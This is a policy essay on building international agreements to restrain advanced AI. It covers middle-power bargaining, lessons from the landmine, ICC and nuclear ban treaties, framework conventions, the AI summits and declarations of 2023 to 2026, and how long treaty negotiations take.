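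Leicht's *Import Imperatives* advises middle powers to negotiate reliable imports of frontier AI instead. Some governments have already succeeded at this. According to Chatham House, the United Arab Emirates gave up its hopes of full technological independence and offered capital and energy for American AI projects. In return, it got privileged access to advanced models and a place in the American data centre network. Any coalition has to compete with deals like this. Washington can give a government access this year, while the coalition can promise it a safer world only if enough other states join.

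Forethought, a research group that studies how societies could handle very advanced AI, has proposed a tougher kind of bargain. It assumes that American companies will probably develop superintelligence and that the United States needs its allies to stay ahead of China. The allies should therefore trade what they have for guaranteed access:

- They could host secure data centres for AI companies, or invest heavily in those companies, in return for a promise of continued access.
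- They could go on supplying chips and equipment only while the United States shared its frontier models, and threaten to sell to China if it stopped.
- Later, they could demand "kill switches" on American data centres, so that they could destroy the data centres if the United States broke the deal.

The threat to supply China is meant to give allies leverage, because without an alternative they have to accept whatever Washington offers. But Taiwan could hardly make that threat when China claims the island, and Japan and South Korea would put their alliances at risk by making it. The kill switches are meant to protect allies if the United States gets superintelligence and no longer needs their chips. They would require American consent, though, and a president is unlikely to let foreign governments hold the means to destroy the country's most valuable infrastructure. A false alarm could also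 start a war.

Forethought's bargains also have a different aim from the middle-power agreement. They would protect the allies' share of the benefits from superintelligence, and a steady supply of chips in return for access would help the United States build it sooner. Forethought does suggest that middle powers demand a pause if the United States seems to be heading for global dominance, but it calls a pause a stopgap and expects that the United States might refuse. In that case, it says, middle powers should demand that the system be designed to refuse orders to attack or subjugate them. Verifying this would be extremely difficult, because inspectors would have to confirm that nobody could later retrain, replace or switch off the system.

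A government can use its chip exports to bargain for access to AI models or to press companies to stop developing more powerful ones, but it cannot use the same shipment for both. If South Korea has promised its memory chips to American companies in return for their latest models, it cannot also threaten to withhold those chips unless the companies stop development. Middle powers that want an agreement on ASI would have to agree on what to ask for before they started to bargain. They could perhaps combine the two aims by asking for access to existing models and for limits on building more powerful ones.

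The large developing countries that the population test brings in would want something else. The Montreal Protocol's fund is a useful guide. Rich members could pay for computing centres in India, Indonesia or Nigeria, open them to inspectors, and use them to run existing models for health, farming and education. Even $10 billion a year would be less than a tenth of the cost of Leicht's allied frontier model. Members could start before the agreement took effect.

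The most valuable thing a coalition could offer either superpower is restraint on its rival. It could promise the United States that, in return for joining, members would keep their embargo on China until China accepted the same limits, and it could make China the same promise about the United States. Each would then have some protection against being the only one to stop. To be believed, the coalition would have to apply its rules evenly from the start, which is difficult for states that depend on one superpower for their defence.

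## Whether treaties change great powers that never join

A coalition might influence the United States and China without punishing them or offering them anything. If most of the world regards a practice as illegitimate, a government that never accepted the ban may still avoid it to protect its reputation or to keep working smoothly with its allies. Three treaties offer evidence on this. Large groups of states banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997, created the International Criminal Court in 1998 and banned nuclear weapons in 2017. The United States, China and Russia belong to none of the three. France and the United Kingdom joined the landmine ban and the court, but not the nuclear ban.

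The political scientist Adam Bower has made the fullest case that treaties the great powers never join do work. In *Norm development without the great powers* (2012), he describes the bet behind the landmine ban and the International Criminal Court, which is that a strict agreement powerful states reject may do more to spread a norm than a weaker one they endorse from the start.

### How a treaty could influence a state that rejects it

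Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* that treaties put social pressure on outsiders as well as members. A treaty turns a general moral concern into a definite rule. Once most states accept it, other governments and campaigners start to judge outsiders by it too. An outsider cannot easily dismiss the rule, because the outsider usually claims to support the underlying principle, such as protecting civilians in war. It therefore has to explain its conduct, and critics can later hold it to that explanation. Breaking the rule also becomes a decision for senior politicians instead of a routine one for field commanders.

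*Authority in the Breach?* (Bower, 2011) examined whether states outside the landmine treaty used landmines and how they justified themselves, because counting members would miss a treaty's influence on states that never join. This approach comes from customary international law, where lawyers look for consistent practice among states and evidence that states think the law requires it.

Georgia, for example, denied laying mines, even though it had not joined the treaty and had no legal duty to avoid them. Sri Lanka admitted laying them but said that its civil war had compelled it to. Bower counts both responses as signs that the norm was strong, since neither government would have bothered to deny or excuse using mines if they were still ordinary weapons. Russia openly described its use of mines in Chechnya and elsewhere as normal policy, and Bower counts this as evidence against the norm's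 influence.

This method makes it rather easy to credit the treaty with influence, because it counts restraint, denial and apology all as evidence. Bower even suggests that uncertainty over whether American forces used mines in Afghanistan may show that officials were sensitive to the norm. A harder test is whether states outside the treaty still hold back when the weapon becomes useful to them.

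### Landmines before and after the ban

By the mid-1990s, UN talks on landmines had produced only modest limits because they needed every state's agreement. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that 122 countries signed in December 1997, and the treaty entered into force in March 1999. It forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines.

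Landmine Monitor, an annual survey by the campaign for the ban, tracks what states have done since. The table compares Bower's count for the late 1990s with the survey's latest findings, taken from ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) and ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

| | Late 1990s | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | 122 signatories | 162 members |
| States that used mines | 17 confirmed over three years | Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran in the latest survey |
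| Producers | More than 50 states had made mines at some time | 12 outsiders had not ruled it out, of which India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be active |

Members have also destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Most of these achievements are changes in members' conduct. The fall in the number of governments using mines is harder to interpret. Only one of the 17 had ratified the treaty when it used mines, but several of the others, including Angola and Sri Lanka, joined later. According to Bower, Myanmar's was the only government still laying mines by 2010, and wars had not become rare enough to explain the drop.

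The United States is the most important case for an AI coalition. It last used mines on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War and stopped exporting them in 1992. In 1994 President Clinton became the first world leader to call for their eventual elimination, but he refused to sign the 1997 treaty because the armed forces wanted to keep mines in Korea. American special forces used some in Afghanistan in 2002 while waiting for helicopters, according to TRT World. Apart from that incident, the United States behaved much like a member for more than two decades. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the country used no other anti-personnel mines in that time, made no new ones and paid for more mine clearance than any other state.

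The treaty cannot have started this restraint, since the export ban came five years earlier, but it may have helped sustain it. The United States removed the mines it had stored in Norway, Italy and Spain, all of which had joined the treaty. Germany and Japan had also joined, but they treated American stocks on their territory as outside their jurisdiction. Allies evidently had some influence, at least where they insisted.

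American policy changed with each administration. In 2004 George W. Bush gave up mines that stay active indefinitely but kept self-destructing ones, arguing that only the long-lasting kind had caused the humanitarian crisis. Barack Obama limited the use of all anti-personnel mines to Korea in 2014, Donald Trump lifted that limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. Biden then sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024. On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded Biden's policy and allowed commanders to use self-destructing mines anywhere.

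Bower would count open permission of this kind as a weakening of the norm. American forces may already have scattered mines in Iran in March 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) cites images of American anti-vehicle mines near villages there. But the treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines, and the images show no anti-personnel ones.

### Russia's neighbours leave

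In 2011 Bower cited Finland, Poland and Lebanon as countries outside the treaty that had avoided using mines on their borders despite a history of aggressive neighbours. Finland and Poland both joined in 2012, apparently because of the norm that had already influenced them as non-members.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided that they might need mines again and left the Mine Ban Treaty. The three Baltic states completed their withdrawals in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Finland, Lithuania and Poland also plan to start making mines. Ukraine told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not allow suspension, and Landmine Monitor has found that Ukraine uses mines. Lebanon, by contrast, has joined the treaty.

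If fear of disapproval keeps states following a treaty's rules, the other members' response to these exits matters a great deal. Abramson reports that at their December 2025 meeting they expressed "regret" over the withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said this was not strong enough. The Baltic states and Poland lost little by leaving, and any government thinking of following them will have noticed.

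The threat from Russia does not fully explain why states left the treaty. Norway also borders Russia, and it stayed, arguing that weakening the stigma against mines would make them easier to use everywhere. Norway's border with Russia is short and far from its main cities, which made staying easier, but its choice suggests that governments facing the same adversary can still weigh the norm differently.

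### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court can prosecute individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. States adopted its statute in 1998 by 120 votes to 7, with the United States and China voting against, and the court opened in 2002. For most of these crimes, it can try citizens of a country that never joined if they commit the crime on a member's territory. The court could therefore prosecute an American soldier without American consent, whereas the landmine treaty imposes no obligations on the United States.

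American governments have opposed the International Criminal Court when it threatened Americans or close allies, but have helped it pursue others. In 2002 Congress authorised the president to use force to free any American the court detained, and the Bush administration then got about 100 governments to promise not to surrender Americans to it. But in 2005 the United States abstained in the Security Council, allowing it to refer the atrocities in Darfur to the court, and in 2011 it voted to refer Libya, as did China and Russia. In 2023 Biden ordered officials to give the court evidence of Russian war crimes in Ukraine.

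The court has also been careful with the United States. In 2020, after its prosecutor began investigating possible American crimes in Afghanistan, the first Trump administration imposed sanctions on her. Biden lifted them in 2021, and later that year her successor said he would concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State instead. E-International Relations' *Review* of Bower's book says he describes this sort of relationship as "mutual accommodation".

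That accommodation ended after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in November 2024. By the end of 2025 the second Trump administration had sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors. One of the judges, Nicolas Guillou of France, said that American companies had closed his accounts and that he had trouble using bank cards even in Europe.

Russia's case is similar. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children. He stayed away from a summit in South Africa that August because South Africa, as a member of the court, would have had a duty to arrest him. A year later he visited Mongolia, also a member, which did not arrest him. The warrant has made his travel more awkward, but it has not changed how Russia fights.

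Bower finds that the court has influenced outsiders less than the landmine ban has, mainly because it intrudes further on sovereignty and depends on states for arrests, evidence and money. The difference matters for AI because a ban on a practice works if outsiders refrain from it, while inspectors need access to laboratories, records and staff. If a coalition's inspectors investigated an American AI company without Washington's consent, the United States could cut them off from banks and cloud services, as it did the court's judges.

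### The nuclear ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the closest of the three to a ban on ASI, because it forbids something that the states that have it consider vital to their security. States adopted it in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, and it entered into force in January 2021. It has more than 70 members, but no nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined.

The treaty has had no visible effect on arsenals. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their weapons, and China's stockpile has more than doubled since 2017, to at least 600 warheads. In 2018 the five veto-holders jointly declared that the treaty would not bind them and did not set new norms. Many states that stayed out of the landmine treaty at least endorsed its aims, so the nuclear treaty did much worse by Bower's measure of how states justify themselves.

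Supporters can credit the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons with some smaller changes. In June 2022 its members condemned all nuclear threats, whether explicit or implicit. That November the G20 leaders, including those of the United States and China, declared such threats "inadmissible". The treaty's members may have helped supply the idea, but Russia's threats over Ukraine had also alarmed many governments that had no interest in the treaty.

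Some investors also responded. In January 2018 the Dutch pension fund ABP announced it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons. One of its tests for excluding a product was whether a worldwide treaty aimed to eliminate it. The companies had no trouble finding other shareholders, and their governments kept placing orders.

### What restraint cost the great powers

Sceptics say that powerful states give up only the weapons they can do without. In *Do Wishes Matter?*, Varda and Popadić (2025) argue that governments accept humanitarian norms only while they see no serious danger to national security. They suggest that the great powers might accept a weaker landmine treaty, banning only mines that cannot destroy themselves. Bush chose a similar policy in 2004, so the United States might have signed such a treaty, but it would not have had to change much.

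The sceptics have the stronger argument about the United States, China and Russia. American forces had little use for anti-personnel mines in Iraq, where they controlled the air and were trying to keep roads open. India and Pakistan, which had not joined the treaty either, laid mines on a huge scale when they nearly went to war in 2001 and 2002, and Russia has done the same in Ukraine.

But stigma can still change a close decision. Suppose that, on a common scale, breaking the norm against landmines would do a government 5 points of harm through lost goodwill and trouble with allies. If mines would bring it 3 points of benefit in a smaller war and 20 in a larger one, it will lay them only in the larger war. That still spares many people, because most wars are not fights for national survival. Even some threatened states will give up a weapon, as Finland did with mines in 2012, although it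 later reversed that decision.

Bower also concludes that, on balance, leaving the great powers out of the landmine ban and the court did no harm, because winning their support would have required weaker rules. This is plausible for mines, since a full ban among most countries clears fields and saves lives whatever the United States does, but much less so for a treaty whose purpose depends on American and Chinese conduct.

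### Would stigma work on AI?

Anti-personnel mines were cheap weapons of modest military value, and campaigners could show the world people who had lost their legs to them. Frontier AI is among the most valuable technologies the United States and China have, and the worst harm from it has not happened yet. Campaigners against ASI have forecasts and laboratory experiments to show, which are unlikely to move the public in the same way.

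Governments could also dispute what the problem is, as Bush did with long-lasting mines. A state that wanted to keep developing ASI could say that only unsafe ASI is objectionable and that its own would be safe. Outsiders could at least check whether a type of mine destroyed itself on time, but nobody has a comparable test for whether an ASI is safe.

AI offers one advantage over mines and nuclear weapons, because private companies do most of the work and care about foreign customers, investors and recruits even if their governments do not. The landmine ban reached at least one company this way. Norway's sovereign wealth fund sold its shares in Singapore Technologies Engineering in 2002 because the company made anti-personnel mines. Singapore never joined the treaty, but in 2015 the company said it had left the business, and the fund later lifted the exclusion. Similar pressure may work less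 well on OpenAI and Anthropic, because advanced models are their main product, while mines were a tiny part of Singapore Technologies Engineering's sales.

Employees can have more influence, because leading AI researchers are scarce and can easily find other jobs. In 2018 thousands of Google's staff protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, when military AI was a larger market and Google's competitors were pursuing it. Mines followed the same pattern over a longer period.

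Foreign markets have already changed what American AI companies do. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to assess and reduce severe risks from their most advanced models. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was an original signatory. The code helps companies comply with a law that already applies to them in Europe, so reputation was only part of their motive. In January 2026 people used Grok, a chatbot from the American company xAI, to make large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the service, Britain opened an investigation, and within weeks xAI restricted the image feature.

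These cases suggest that some AI rules could influence outsiders much more easily than others.

| Rule | Likely effect on outsiders | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety plans and report incidents | Fairly strong | Compliance is cheap, and a company can use the same procedures everywhere |
| Ban uses that harm identifiable people, such as sexual deepfakes | Fairly strong | Victims can speak out, and few governments would defend the practice |
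| Pass common safety tests before release | Moderate | Companies want foreign customers, but can skip the tests for models they use only internally |
| Ban autonomous weapons that target people | Moderate in peacetime, weak in a major war | Armed forces would probably treat them much as they treated mines |
| Cap training runs or ban ASI | Weak | The expected gain is enormous, and a developer could hide a violation |

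Even a strong norm would usually leave a few violators. When the number of states laying mines falls from 17 to five, fewer people step on mines. But with ASI, if the weakest-link argument is right, one remaining violator could leave the danger almost as great as before.

A treaty against ASI could still make ASI harder to build in countries that never join. If researchers came to see the work as disreputable, some would refuse to do it, and a company might fall months behind while replacing them. Others might report a secret project to journalists or to the coalition. Such resistance would probably have more effect in the United States, where staff can protest and change employers freely, than in China, where the government has much more control over companies and the press. American officials would then have a reason to portray the treaty as a gift to China, and researchers who accepted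 that view might decide they had a duty to stay.

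## From declarations to binding rules, and the time it takes

The landmine and nuclear bans imposed their full obligations as soon as they took effect. Many other treaties began with general promises and added binding limits later, and AI diplomacy has mostly followed that pattern so far. The usual path is for governments to agree first on principles, such as keeping AI under human control, and then to test models using shared methods and report incidents to each other. They then write a framework convention and finally add protocols with specific limits. MIRI's staged path for the United States and China starts in much the same way.

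Governments commit to only a little more at each stage, so cautious ones find it easier to begin. But nothing forces them to go on, and somebody could build dangerous AI before they finish.

### How a framework convention leads to limits

The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer obliged its parties to cooperate on research and share information, and it set up regular meetings at which they could negotiate protocols. It did not limit any chemicals. A protocol is a separate treaty, so joining the convention does not commit a state to later limits. The United States could join an AI framework convention, take part in its meetings and still refuse a protocol that capped training. This makes a convention easier to join, but it also makes a long list of members weak evidence that limits will follow.

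The wait for the first protocol with real limits has varied a lot. States agreed the Montreal Protocol two and a half years after the Vienna Convention. European and North American governments agreed to cut sulphur emissions six years after their 1979 convention on air pollution, and climate negotiators took five and a half years to get from the 1992 convention to the Kyoto Protocol. The World Health Organization's members adopted a tobacco convention in 2003 and agreed its first protocol, on smuggling, in 2012.

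The parties to the Montreal Protocol can also tighten its limits without a new treaty. A two-thirds majority can speed up the phase-out of a chemical that the protocol already covers, and the decision binds every party about six months later, even those that voted against it. In 1987 industrialised countries agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 1998. In 1990 the parties replaced this with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

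An AI protocol could treat its training threshold in the same way, so members could lower it by vote instead of waiting for every parliament to ratify the change.

### A framework convention designed for AI

The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, has outlined what such a convention might look like for AI. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) gives it three aims: sharing the benefits of AI, reducing its global risks, and making legitimate decisions about its future. The paper lists nine possible protocols, on subjects such as access to AI, military uses, manipulation and concentration of power.

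The protocol they consider most urgent covers public safety and security. It would sort AI into four levels of risk.

| Risk | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Low | No internationally coordinated regulation |
| Higher | Regulation and licences based on common safety standards |
| Very high | Development and use only inside an international joint laboratory |
| Extreme | Prohibited until sufficient safety measures exist |

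A council would make the main political decisions, with advice from a scientific commission. An agency would set standards and monitor whether members followed them, and a separate body would settle disputes. If a company wanted to train an unusually capable model, the commission would presumably advise on the danger, the council would assign the model to a level, and the agency would check that the company followed the rules for that level.

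Cass-Beggs and colleagues want states to adopt the convention and its first protocols as soon as possible and improve them over time. This could save years. The climate convention took about three years from the first negotiating session to entry into force, and the Montreal Protocol took about two. At the same pace, an AI convention and protocol would take about five years if negotiators waited for the convention to enter into force before starting on the protocol, but about three if they negotiated both together.

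The design fits the coalition-first route, because a core group of states could adopt the safety protocol before others did. Cass-Beggs and colleagues add that the protocol should eventually apply to everyone, so that no country can build AI that puts the rest of humanity at risk. But if the core group did not include the United States and China, the joint laboratory would start well behind the leading companies and have no control over them, and the coalition would have to pay for it.

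The promise to share benefits could help recruit countries. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that governments are more likely to accept redistribution, and to honour it, if they commit to it before the gains arrive. A rich country that does not yet know whether its companies will dominate AI may agree to share profits it would refuse to share once it had them. The United States is already fairly confident that its companies will be among the winners, so this argument probably applies better to Europe and Japan.

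### Starting in the General Assembly

A similar proposal would start inside the UN. The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former presidents of the Assembly, convened an expert panel on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most or all intellectual tasks. The futurist Jerome Glenn chaired it, and its members included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent computer scientists. In its 2025 report, the panel asked the Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and to consider:

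- an observatory to track progress and give early warning,
- an international system to certify that AGI is secure and trustworthy,
- a framework convention with levels of risk, joint research facilities and red lines,
- a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency.

A veto cannot prevent such a session, because Article 20 of the UN Charter requires the Secretary-General to convene one if a majority of UN members ask for it. The Assembly could then launch negotiations or vote to adopt a finished text, as it did with the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996.

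The Assembly would give every state a part in writing the convention, and so a better reason to accept it than if a core group wrote it. But states with very different aims would all have to be satisfied or outvoted, and a text that 150 governments could support might well leave out the red lines. The Assembly also cannot solve the problem of American and Chinese consent.

### Four summits

Governments began the first stage at a summit in Bletchley Park, Britain, in November 2023. They have since held three more summits in the series, and none of their declarations is legally binding.

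| Summit | Who signed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | The first national AI safety institutes and an international scientific report on AI safety |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, but not China, signed the ministers' statement, and 16 companies signed safety commitments | A network of safety institutes, and published safety frameworks from about a dozen companies |
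| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India but not the United States or the United Kingdom | No new commitments on severe risks |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China | Voluntary projects, mainly to widen access to AI |

The first two summits produced useful results quickly. At Seoul, ministers also said they intended to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, meaning levels of capability at which a model would be too dangerous without further safeguards. They hoped to have proposals by the Paris summit nine months later. That would have been an important step towards a treaty, because negotiators cannot write a limit without deciding what to measure, but the Paris summit ended without any agreed thresholds.

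The number of signatories more than tripled between Bletchley Park and New Delhi, while the focus moved from catastrophic risks to economic opportunity and access. Wider participation contributed to this shift, as did the hosts' different priorities and the American government's change of position after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. The United States and China both signed the New Delhi declaration partly because it required so little of them.

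### Common testing

The second stage is most advanced among the national AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models and study how to make them safer. Nine countries and the EU, but not China, launched an international network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

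The members have tested models together, including in several languages and on tasks where a model acts as an agent, and found that small differences in method could change the results. A treaty that required developers to pass a safety test would need to settle such differences first, so the joint testing is valuable preparation even though it binds nobody. An institute that finds a dangerous capability usually has no power to stop a company from releasing the model.

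The network's emphasis has also changed. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that June the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network later dropped "safety" from its name too, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new names may have helped keep the Trump administration involved in technical work it would have rejected under the old names.

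### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's framework convention is the only AI treaty at the third stage. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Norway and the EU were among the first to sign when it opened for signature in September 2024. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025. It needs just five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. A year after it opened, about fifteen states and the EU had signed, but none had ratified.

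The parties must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They also have to assess risks and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. But the convention has large exemptions:

- It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security.
- It generally leaves out research and development on systems that are not yet available for use.
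- Each party can choose whether to apply the convention's rules to private companies or address their risks through other measures.

These exemptions made the convention easier to sign, but they remove most of what an agreement on ASI would have to cover. A company training a very powerful model would be a private actor doing research on an unreleased system. Members could add a protocol on such research later, but they would first have to reverse their 2024 decision to exempt it. Writing a separate convention would probably be simpler.

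### Four initiatives in ten weeks

AI diplomacy sped up in the autumn of 2026. At the General Assembly's annual high-level week, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Between 21 September and 30 November, governments and the UN launched four initiatives on controlling advanced AI.

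Finland and Norway began with a declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The president of the European Commission signed it, as did leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories called for mandatory testing before companies release models and for shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. This came closer to describing a treaty body than any earlier declaration by so many governments.

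The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states among the first signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had signed the Finnish and Norwegian text. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and its text added a reference to verification. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

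Companies made some of the most specific promises in Paris. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others said they would be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, which the Council of Europe's convention largely does not cover. The companies also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them plenty of room to refuse. The governments and companies plan to publish their non-sensitive test results in a common format.

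The Paris Call is weaker on institutions than the September text. Its signatories agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incident reports would help. They set no deadlines or shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked force.

Two weeks later, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, "within the next year". allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) has more cautious wording, in which Guterres describes a call from Bridgetown for states to "begin discussions" on the framework. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches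 to testing and basic transparency. Neither version commits any government to a treaty. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will arrive under a successor whom the UN has not yet chosen.

The summit's Call to Action was mainly about money. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that it urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips, similar to the computing centres a coalition might offer large developing countries. Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

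The Paris Call meanwhile kept growing. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, French President Emmanuel Macron said its signatories included 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders. He argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before entering a market. If the EU adopted that condition, the declaration would start to bind foreign companies without a treaty.

The last of the four initiatives is Britain's Manchester Compact. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had already proposed a G20 deal on AI in September, when he said Britain could be an "honest broker" between the EU, the United States and China (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he set out four principles (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about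 risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public must be confident that AI is a force for good.

The compact has no text yet, so nobody has signed it. Even if the G20 agreed on one, it would be a political commitment, not a treaty. As a small next step, Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Burnham would need the agreement of Trump, who has called warnings about existential danger from AI a "HOAX".

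Three years after the Bletchley Park summit, governments have repeatedly restated the principles and have begun common testing. Incident reporting is just starting, and the US–China channel and the Paris Call are separate efforts. There is a framework convention on AI and human rights but none on dangerous capabilities, and no government has begun formal negotiations on a protocol to limit training.

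### Is there enough time?

The main objection to building an agreement in stages is that it is too slow. Burnham's appeal followed a 29 November letter from the AI Security Institute (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute wrote that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". It also found no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. Though highly uncertain, the institute believed that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

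Treaties take longer. Times in the table run from the start of formal negotiations or, for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, from the first full draft.

| Treaty | Talks began | Text agreed | In force | Years in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test-Ban Treaty | October 1958 | July 1963 | October 1963 | 4.9 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | June 1968 | March 1970 | 4.5 |
| US–Soviet treaty on missile defences | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | 2.9 |
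| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | September 1992 | April 1997 | 17.1 |
| US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6.5 |
| Vienna Convention (ozone) | January 1982 | March 1985 | September 1988 | 6.7 |
| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | July 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 0.3 |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2.1 |
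| UN climate convention | February 1991 | May 1992 | March 1994 | 3.1 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force | Almost 33 so far |
| Kyoto Protocol | August 1995 | December 1997 | February 2005 | 9.5 |
| Landmine ban | October 1996 | September 1997 | March 1999 | 2.4 |

The median is a little under five years. If negotiators started on an AI treaty in January 2027 and took that long, it would enter into force in the autumn of 2031. That is late in the range of dates forecasters give for the automation of AI research. The table also makes diplomacy look faster and more successful than it is, because it leaves out the years of discussion before formal talks and all the negotiations that never produced a text.

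A fixed limit would lose much of its value during the talks. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10²⁴ operations at the start would have to fall to about 6 × 10²¹ after 4.7 years to keep preventing the same models from being trained.

Burnham has accepted that the world cannot wait until the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027 to act. He cited as evidence that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

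The objection applies to both routes. The two treaties that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated alone took 2.9 and 6.5 years, while the landmine ban and the Montreal Protocol took less than two and a half years with dozens of states involved. Small groups do have an advantage at ratification. The three states that wrote the Partial Test-Ban Treaty brought it into force within three months of agreeing the text, while the Chemical Weapons Convention, which needed 65 ratifications, took more than four years. But a coalition can get some of this advantage by requiring fewer ratifications.

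### Applying a treaty before it is in force

States can follow a treaty before ratifying it. Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, they can agree to apply all or part of it provisionally. States applied the GATT provisionally from January 1948 until the 1990s, and it never formally entered into force.

States can be held liable for breaching these duties. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal nevertheless ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion for breaching the treaty by dismantling the oil company Yukos.

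Provisional application works best for measures governments can already take under their own laws. The GATT's founders could keep existing laws that conflicted with many of its trade rules, so they did not have to ask their parliaments to change those laws first. An AI coalition could probably start sharing incident reports and test results on the day its members signed. A cap on training would be harder to apply provisionally, since most governments have no legal power to stop a company from running its own computers. Countries could pass laws granting that power during the negotiations, but a parliament may be unwilling to restrict its own companies before it knows what other countries will accept.

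A state can also end provisional application just by giving notice that it does not intend to join. Provisional application therefore helps an agreement start quickly but does little to hold a reluctant member.

### Treaty texts for use after a crisis

Another way to save time is to write the treaty before there is political support for it. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), argues that binding global rules may be possible only after an AI crisis. It says the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its industry, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models. A crisis could change both governments' calculations, but perhaps only for a short time.

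Wilkinson and colleagues looked at the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic, and concluded that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions and expertise. They therefore recommend "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks and separate modules that states could adopt quickly, with red lines agreed in advance. They also recommend that governments give their AI safety institutes a formal role in a crisis and decide beforehand what would trigger emergency powers.

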